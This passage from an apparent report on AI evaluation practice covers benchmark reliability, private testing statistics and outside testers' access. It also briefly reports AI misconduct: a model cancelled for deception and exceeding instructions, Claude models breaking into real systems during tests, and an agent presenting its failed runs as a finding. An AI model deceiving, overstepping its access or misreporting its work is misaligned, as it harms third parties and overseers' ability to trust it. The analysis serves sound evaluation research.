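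By September METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR ran only a few tests itself during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. An outside assessment made this way can catch faulty reasoning by the developer but has little protection against faulty data.

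### When internal tests bring bad news

Developers' own tests can stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. People had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, so OpenAI probably gave something up by cancelling it.

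This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can report an unwelcome result and that its managers will sometimes act on it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will disclose such decisions, because it confirmed this one only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other models failed such tests, or how many passed after someone relaxed the standard.

Developers have also voluntarily published unfavourable findings about their own models. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them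 to the internet.

The way Anthropic found the fourth case supports both sides. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, which it published in July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained another break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An outside group could not have searched on that scale without the company's help, but the company might not have found its mistake so soon if it had not been preparing to share the records.

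### What common rules would solve

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers agree on shared methods for public benchmarks as a stopgap, and that outside organisations eventually run the tests. Nobody has measured how much the stopgap would help, but the cases above suggest that rules alone could largely prevent three of the five ways to mislead listed at the start of this section: changing the tools or number of tries, dropping tasks, and making unequal comparisons. The confusion over SWE-bench would mostly disappear if every developer used the same tasks, tools and number of runs. If developers had to publish each headline score with the score at the settings customers get, o3's 25% would have appeared beside its 10%.

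Even neutral testers need rules about what developers may enter and must disclose. Visitors with no stake in the result judged Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena, but the score still misled people because the Arena had not required Meta to say clearly which model it had entered. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every variant's score and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time.

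Common test rules would do less about hidden attempts and missing tests. On a public benchmark, a developer can run a hundred variants on its own machines and report one, without outsiders seeing the rest. ImageNet's organisers caught Baidu's extra attempts because they ran the scoring server. A rule could require developers to report on bias or energy use, but someone would still need access to the company's records to check the energy figures. Common rules would also have made little difference to METR's disagreement with Anthropic, which was about how much the evidence could prove.

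A single set-up can also be unfair, because developers train models to work with particular tools. The essay therefore suggests that an outside tester run each model twice, once with standard tools and once with the developer's own, and publish both scores. Developers would hand over a near-final model at least a week before its release. That should be long enough for many automated benchmarks, but METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and still relied mainly on Anthropic's figures.

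## Whether public scores predict results on a particular task

Even if every developer followed common rules and every published score were accurate, the hospital in Groningen would still have to decide what the scores mean for its discharge letters. The claim that only private tests are worth reading depends largely on whether public scores predict results on a particular task like this. A score in science or programming helps predict how well a model summarises patients' records if models that do well at one task tend to do well at others, but it is of little use outside its own subject if each task needs a separate ability.

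### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common. It used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with that correlation put about 77% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects.

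A common factor is a single quantity that accounts for much of this agreement. Researchers often estimate it with principal component analysis, starting from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark:

1. They subtract each benchmark's average from its column, and usually rescale the columns so that all vary equally.
2. They find the weights, one per benchmark, that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. These totals are the first component.
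3. They divide the variance of the totals by the variance of the whole table, which gives the share that the first component explains.
4. They repeat the process on what is left to find the second component, and so on.

If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variance. For ten benchmarks, that is 10% if they are unrelated, 55% if r is 0.5 and 82% if r is 0.8.

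Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component explains about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance among 77 models on older standard benchmarks, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks with tools, using only its scores on simpler benchmarks and a formula fitted to weaker models.

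Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variance in every group of models with complete scores, but some groups were tiny. The scores of six models can vary in at most five independent directions, so two factors are bound to explain much of the variation. More convincingly, they hid half of each model's scores and estimated them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points.

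Nobody knows why the common factor is so strong. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters to the hospital because, in a contingent world, public scores are a guide only to the kinds of task developers have worked on, which may not include reading a Dutch ward's abbreviations.

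A weaker second component gives slight support to the contingent view. Models that scored high on it did well at agentic tasks such as operating computers, but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. As a better test, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has been trained on and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. A firm's private test set is close to such a benchmark.

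### Models far apart and models close together

Suppose a model's score on any task is its general ability plus a part specific to that task, which varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 5 points. An average over many benchmarks comes close to the general ability, because the specific parts mostly cancel out. If one model leads another by D points on that average, the chance that it also does better on a particular new task is

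Φ(D / (5 × √2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Lead on the public average | Chance of also being better on the task |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 99.8% |
| 10 points | 92% |
| 5 points | 76% |
| 2 points | 61% |
| 1 point | 56% |

The 5-point figure is invented, and it would be larger for an unusual task. But whatever its value, a large public lead is strong evidence that a model will do better on the task, while a small lead predicts the better model little more reliably than chance.

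Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar pattern in real scores. Their predictions put 83.8% of all pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart. A buyer can expect somewhat lower accuracy, because in some of these pairs only one score was predicted and the other was already known, which is easier than predicting both. A buyer also doesn't know in advance how far apart two models' true scores are on its own task.

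Published correlations are also too optimistic for someone choosing among the latest models. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark. GPT-2 loses to a 2025 model at everything, and including such pairs raises the correlation. In the simple example above, the correlation between two tasks is

V / (V + 25)

where V is the variance of general ability among the models compared. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, as it might across several years of models, the correlation is 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, as it might be among this year's best, the correlation is 0.50.

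This also explains how the invoice firm's weights could reverse a leaderboard. Both models in that example averaged 80 across the three tasks, so they had the same general ability but different strengths. If one model had trailed by 20 points on every task, no choice of weights could have put it ahead.

### Comparisons with organisations' own tasks

Few researchers have compared public rankings with rankings on an organisation's own work, and firms rarely publish the results of their private tests. The most direct comparison comes from Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-document company. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on public administration tasks and ranked them once on public datasets alone and once on public and internal datasets together.

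| | Summarisation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.914 | 0.877 |
| Average change in rank | 3.5 places | 4.2 places |
| Models that moved at least 5 places | 12 of 39 | 16 of 39 |
| Models in both top tens | 7 | 6 |

The public data gave a good general picture, but the order changed more among the higher-ranked models, which are the ones a buyer would consider.

The correlations overstate the agreement between public and internal results because the combined ranking includes the public data. For summarisation, two of the four equally weighted datasets were public. If the public and internal scores had equal variance, a correlation of 0.914 between the public and combined scores would correspond to about 0.67 between the public and internal scores.

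Some of the changes in rank, however, are noise. One internal dataset had only 40 examples. In question answering, 16 models were statistically tied for first place, so a model could fall ten places without being noticeably worse. Dalerci and colleagues also gave 15 models the same task on the same set of EU legal documents, with the prompt worded in three different ways. Some models moved by as many as seven places.

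*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, has a public and a private set of tasks. The rank correlation between models' scores on the two sets was 0.90 to 1.00, depending on which ability the researchers left out. However, they tested only five models on both sets, and with five models, swapping two adjacent ranks is enough to lower the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The result is encouraging but very weak evidence that public scores predict private ones.

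Agents' results may be harder to predict. A contest for industrial maintenance agents scored teams on both a public leaderboard and hidden tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the correlation between the two scores was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 in the execution track. The team that led the public execution leaderboard scored 72.73 there and 45.45 on the hidden tasks. The paper concludes that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to establish this. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, give a 95% range of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and call the result only suggestive. The contest also ranked systems that teams had built, so it is weak evidence about choosing between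 models.

Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank systems partly by how well their results hold up on new tasks. They cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85, but concede that the existing evidence is too limited to confirm their case.

### A medical trial with real users

Public scores can also mislead because benchmarks usually leave out the person using the model. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with it.

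*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the user makes. Reiter used this trial as his example of a failure shared by several models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant.

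The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had to consult a model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two scenarios, decided what to do and named the medical conditions behind the decision. Each group gave 600 responses.

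The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users had succeeded, the control group's success rate would be about 47%. The model users were right about what to do in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not detectably different from the control group.

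Much of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. On their own, the models found a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important information. General practitioners have told Reiter that getting accurate information from patients is often the hardest part of a diagnosis.

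Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so their answers were only slightly more relevant than the models' suggestions. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

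Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, covering the same medical conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on MedQA but participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

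The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. The simulated results weakly predicted which scenarios real people would handle correctly, but did not predict which conditions they would identify.

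Differences between the models mostly disappeared when people used them. Tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right response 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did detectably better than the control group, so a buyer who chose GPT-4o for its higher score would have gained little.

The participants acted out scenarios rather than describing their own symptoms, and they used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, so the percentages should not be applied to them, but a high exam score is not evidence that a model asks better questions.

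### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They recorded how each benchmark's makers defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

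About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The choice of questions can limit what a score predicts even if every question is sound. The reviewers give the example of the AIME competition, which forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which an accountant would need to know.

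The review covered only what the papers reported, so a benchmark with no reported evidence of validity may still be valid. The common factor is a reason to think many of them are partly valid as measures of general ability, because even a badly designed test can identify the stronger models. But a test called "medical reasoning" may rank models correctly overall and show almost nothing about their medical reasoning that a coding test would not.

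Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that even a valid measure of a model's output is the wrong thing to measure. They want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as

utility = what a person can do after using the system − what they could do before

with separate results for different people, goals and settings. Suppose a junior programmer completes 60% of a set of tasks alone and 80% with an assistant, but after six months of using it completes only 50% alone. The assistant adds 20 percentage points on the first day, yet the programmer's own skill has fallen by 10. A coding benchmark would record neither number.

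They collected 28 cases in which systems with good test results disappointed in use, and sorted them into three kinds of failure:

- **Proxy displacement.** Evaluators measure something convenient in place of what matters, such as whether code runs when the buyer also needs it to be secure.
- **Temporal collapse.** Evaluators mistake a short-term gain for a lasting one, as when students do better with an assistant but do not retain what they studied.
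- **Distributional concealment.** A good average hides bad results for some groups or settings.

These cases prove that the failures happen, but not how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj did not collect a matching sample of successes. Several cases involve older systems that do not generate text. One of these, a widely used program for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), missed 67% of sepsis cases in use. Its good results had come from internal validation, so its failure supports outside checks more than it counts against public benchmarks. Mondal and Bhardwaj call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" for systems with serious consequences, and still recommend benchmarks for tracking ability where little is at stake.

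### When a public score is enough

Public scores can be enough to choose a model when one is far ahead, the task resembles those in the benchmarks, and mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. Someone who wants help drafting routine emails gains little from testing a model that trails by 20 points across many benchmarks.

More often, the score only helps shorten the list of models to test. If the invoice firm ran all 39 of the models in *MÖVE* five times on each of its 50 invoices, it would have 9,750 outputs to grade. Testing only the ten models with the best public scores would cut this to 2,500. The firm might miss the best model for its invoices, since three or four of the top ten changed in the German study, but it would probably find a good one. It should then ignore small differences in the public scores and choose based on its own test results.

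Public scores help little in choosing a model when the top models score almost the same, as they did on Humanity's First Exam. They also predict results poorly when those results depend on rare errors, unusual material or what people do with the answers. The hospital's summaries involve all three, so the hospital cannot rely on a public ranking.

Public scores transfer poorly, but a practitioner who ignored all outside work for that reason would have missed the medical trial, an independent academic study led by the University of Oxford. A company planning a health chatbot could easily have given a model the trial's ten scenarios, seen it name a relevant condition 95% of the time, and launched. That private test would have used the right medical problems but not revealed the failure that the trial found.

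## What private testing can and cannot show

Private tests leave out the people who will use the model, and most are too small to tell two similar models apart or to catch a rare fault. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much a test of a given size can establish.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose model A passes 80 of 100 tasks and model B passes 75. If the firm drew a separate random sample of tasks for each model, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

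√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 points.

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 11.6 points. A's true lead could be anything from −7 to +17 points, so the test has not established that A is better. Two equally good models would differ by at least 5 points in more than 40% of such tests.

For a 5-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the firm needs about

1.96² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 530 tasks

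for each model. Even then, a true lead of 5 points would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance shrinks the measured gap as often as it widens it. Detecting the lead four times out of five takes about 1,090 tasks.

The firm can do much better by giving both models the same tasks. Suppose both pass 70 and both fail 15, while only A passes 10 and only B passes 5. The totals are still 80 and 75, but the standard error is now

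√(10 + 5 − (10 − 5)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

Testing both models on the same tasks removes the risk that one gets easier tasks. It also cuts the number of tasks needed for a 5-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors from about 530 to about 230. But with 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −2.5 to +12.5 points. Only the 15 tasks on which the models disagree help show which is better, and two equally good models would split those 10–5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time.

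Repeated runs add less than they seem to. If the invoice firm runs each of its 50 invoices five times, it has 250 outputs, but a model that misreads an odd invoice once will probably misread it again. When results on the same invoice have a correlation of ρ, m runs on each of n invoices are worth about

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

separate invoices. With ρ at 0.8, the 250 outputs are worth about 60 invoices. The repeats do show how consistent a model is, but new invoices would do more to separate two models.

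A firm that tests many models and picks the one with the highest score will also tend to overestimate that model, which is the same problem that inflated scores on Chatbot Arena. If ten equally good models each have a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be up to 6 points too high on average. The firm can correct for this by testing the winner again on tasks it has not used before.

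### What 300 clean runs prove

A hospital that checks 300 summaries and finds no dangerous omissions can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But the hospital cannot rule out a rate just under 1%.

After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

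| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

At a failure rate of 1%, about 11 of the 1,065 patients who left the Groningen hospital in one week would have had a dangerously incomplete summary.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the test cases resemble future ones. Three hundred summaries of the same 30 records would be much weaker evidence, and the count must restart whenever the model or prompt changes. Reaching 3,000 is also expensive when clinicians do the marking, since two clinicians spending five minutes each on every summary would need 500 hours in total. The simplest public-good argument for shared testing is that ten hospitals using the same product and marking rules could check 300 summaries each and pool the results.

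### How product teams test

The 19 product builders whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 relied mostly on human judgement. Many began with informal checks, 17 collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers. The maker of a creative writing assistant gave the model the same prompt for a series of characters and marked the lines out of ten in a large spreadsheet. This was systematic, but the marks were still one person's impressions of how real the lines sounded.

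Seventeen of the 19 also had trouble turning their results into improvements. One team could get a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing whether the cause was the prompt, the document search, the model's settings or a combination of these. Another interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if a chatbot scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how well the documents it has been given support its answers. Nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product. A third described teams that launched with known faults because the test results came too late.

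Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time, record the effect and decide in advance what they can adjust if a component fails. This is how a diagnostic study works, on a small scale. They also defend informal checks, which they think pick up qualities that formal measures miss. Such checks are therefore useful for finding problems, but an impression will not reliably separate two models that differ by 5 points. The interviews cannot show how common these habits are, because the researchers recruited people partly through their own professional networks.

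Large companies have similar difficulties. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied teams at Microsoft that were adding language models to products. They interviewed 26 people and received 332 survey responses, of which 182 covered work with language models. The survey results included these problems:

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Manual testing is laborious | 76.6% |
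| Tests that use a language model as the grader are unreliable | 65.6% |
| Results before launch do not match measures taken in use | 49.7% |
| Teams choose measures ad hoc | 46.5% |
| Retesting after a change of model is difficult | 40.4% |
| Teams lack proper or consistent evaluation | 36.3% |

Fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people the researchers emailed replied, and those with complaints may have been more eager to reply. Tools have also improved since 2024. But Microsoft had far more money and expertise than most firms that use language models, so a lack of resources was probably not the only cause of its teams' difficulties.

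### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Experienced staff may not be the best judges of whether a tool helps them. METR tested this in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

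The researchers calculated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI than without it. Experts in economics had predicted that AI would cut the programmers' time by 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

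These programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and the models are now far out of date. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers' misjudgement is better established, because even if AI slowed them by only 2%, their estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points. A firm that had asked its staff whether the tool saved time would have got the wrong answer.

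METR got different results in a second experiment, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) discusses this experiment, which covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish that AI saved time, just as 80 passes against 75 do not establish that A is the better model.

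METR (2026) thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not time people accurately when they ran several AI agents at once. It therefore considers the data unreliable for judging how much AI now helps. A company that waits to test a tool until its staff depend on it will have the same trouble finding people to work without it.

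One solution is to compare two AI models by giving each participant one of them. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. The researchers randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task and does not show how either model compares with no AI. But a firm choosing between two models could copy the design.

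People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than most experiments suggest. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. AI may well have made most of these people faster by 2026, but the survey is weak evidence of how much.

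A firm that replaces opinions with measurements can still measure the wrong thing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised programmers' productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision. A firm that counted only the code its programmers wrote would have overestimated the agents' value. It could find the bottleneck in its own records, but only if it thought to check review times.

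### Graders with shifting standards

People's standards for whether an answer passes can change as they mark, a problem known as criteria drift. A clerk who has seen twenty invoices with a missing due date may start to fail answers that seemed acceptable at first. If the clerk marks all of model A's answers before model B's, a stricter standard for the second batch will make B look worse. Lowering B's pass rate by 5 points in this way would be enough to create A's lead over B.

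The firm can keep revising its pass rule while it explores a new task, but before the final comparison it should fix the rule, hide the models' names and shuffle their answers. The clerk can also re-mark some early answers at the end to check whether the marking standard has changed.

Colleagues may disagree about the standard from the start. At one company in van der Maden's interviews, the designers, product managers and engineers meant different things by "quality". They settled on groundedness because it was the measure they rejected least, which gives little reason to expect that it tracks what customers want.

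Only three of the 19 interviewees used a language model as a judge. One who refused called such a judge a "black box" whose reasoning nobody could trace. Another found it more useful to have a model point out specific weak passages and then make the final decision himself.

An AI judge applies its standard quickly, but it can favour one model's answers. Say that A's answers are really correct 80% of the time and B's 75%. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from either model. It also passes 30% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes read more smoothly. The scores would be

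A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%

B: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 86%.

The judge has put the worse model first, and running more tasks would only make the firm more confident in the wrong ranking. If people mark a sample of the same answers, the firm can correct each score with

true pass rate = (score − f) / (h − f),

where f is the share of wrong answers the judge passes and h is the share of correct ones. For A, that gives (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 80%.

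But f is hard to estimate for a good model because it makes few mistakes. Model A gives only 20 wrong answers in 100 tasks, so an estimate of 30% for f has a standard error of about 10 points. If f were really 20% or 40%, A's corrected score would be 83% or 76%. That range is too wide to separate A from B, so the firm needs people to mark far more of the wrong answers before it can trust the correction.

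### What a private test misses

The rule of three does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps trying requests until one works rather than sending a random sample of ordinary ones. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing with three hundred polite customer questions reveals very little about this risk. Duke's security staff needed four months to find Scout's weaknesses by trying to break it.

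Rare inputs cause failures even without an attacker. Ten of the 26 people Nahar and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft mentioned bugs that had reached customers because testing had missed unusual cases. One described a feature that sometimes printed all of its hidden instructions.

A firm can easily miss harm to people outside it, because they do not complain to the team that runs the test. For example, an employer's model might recommend 80% of male applicants for interview and 75% of equally qualified women. To establish that gap from its records, the employer would need about 530 applicants of each sex, by the same calculation as for models A and B. A small employer may never have that many, but an outside researcher could combine records from several employers. The employer could also give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the name. This test costs little and does not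 need a large pool of applicants, but the employer would have to think of it and want to know the result.

The hardest faults to find are those that nobody on the team has imagined. Van der Maden and colleagues heard from teams that tested only the "happy path", in which users do what the designers expect. Some struggled even to guess what users would ask. One small team was satisfied with its training chatbot until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. In another case, engineers watching a test thought they had seen a bug, but the user was delighted because the system had done what she wanted.

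The chatbot team discovered its mistake without help from a university or a government institute, by asking someone unlike its own members. Private testing can therefore find some faults its designers did not foresee, if the firm brings in varied users and watches what happens after launch. The firm can also learn from published studies about faults that other people have already found. A company that had read METR's first trial, for instance, would know to time its programmers as well as ask them how fast they worked.

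### When a small relevant test beats a large benchmark

Practitioners rightly answer the statistical objections by pointing out that a public benchmark with 10,000 questions can measure the wrong task very precisely. Epoch AI, for example, gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

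One of Astra's mistakes shows why Epoch's staff had to read the work. Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who checked only whether the experiment had produced a result could have accepted that finding.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard, including the two that led its own index of public benchmark scores. The models fell so far short that eleven tasks were enough to show they could not yet take over this work, but eleven would not be enough to rank two models that both scored 65%. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most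 of the time, and it now partly automates that step, so the score understates how useful the models are to Epoch.

The trade-off between relevance and size can be put in numbers. The example of public leaderboards assumed that a model's result on a particular task differs from its general ability by about 5 points. For the gap between two models, that makes a typical error of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points, and adding questions to the benchmark does not reduce it. The error of a private test does shrink as the firm adds tasks. If the two models disagree as often as A and B did, the private test catches up with even an unlimited public benchmark at these sizes:

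| Typical difference between a model's result on the task and its general ability | Private tasks needed to match the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 185 |
| 5 points | 30 |
| 10 points | 8 |

A firm with unusual work can therefore learn more from a few dozen of its own tasks than from any leaderboard. A firm whose work closely resembles the benchmark needs a much larger test to improve on the leaderboard. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the firm's work and that the grading is sound.

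A firm does not always need proof before it chooses a model. If A and B cost the same and the firm has no other evidence, the paired result of 80 to 75 gives A about a 90% chance of being the better model, so choosing A is sensible. The margin of error matters more if A costs twice as much or if switching to it would take months.

But the firm usually has other evidence. Suppose B leads by 6 points on the public average. Weighting the two results by their precision reduces A's estimated lead from 5 points to 2.5, and the chance that A is better from 90% to about 77%. The private test deserves more weight here, but ignoring the public score would make the firm overconfident, which is an argument against the strong claim that only private results are worth reading.

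The practitioner's reply works best when errors are common and easy to recognise and correct, as they are for many invoices. It fails when one rare error matters more than average performance. Thirty invoices may be enough to choose between two models, but a hospital that found no errors in thirty discharge summaries still could not rule out that the model makes a dangerous omission in nearly one summary in ten.

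## Outside testers' access and independence, and whether companies act on their findings

A hospital that can check only 300 summaries would benefit from an outside group that checked 30,000, or that looked for faults the hospital had not thought of. But for a closed model, the developer decides how much access the group gets, which limits what it can test. The testing also does patients little good if the developer doesn't act on the findings.

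### From an ordinary account to a desk inside the company

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. The table covers the first part and adds embedding, which developers began to offer later in 2026.

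| Kind of access | What testers can do | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Send requests and read the replies | The developer, in its terms of service |
| Special account | Test a version before release, sometimes with safeguards off or the model's reasoning visible | The developer, by agreement |
| Grey-box access | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each word | The developer, by agreement |
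| White-box access | Read all the internal calculations and retrain the model | The developer, by agreement, unless the model is open-weight |
| Embedding | Work inside the company, with some of its records, staff and unreleased models | The developer and the evaluator, by contract |

An ordinary account is cheap, but the developer's filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits can keep a sample too small. Special accounts remove some of these obstacles. OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests are often short. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

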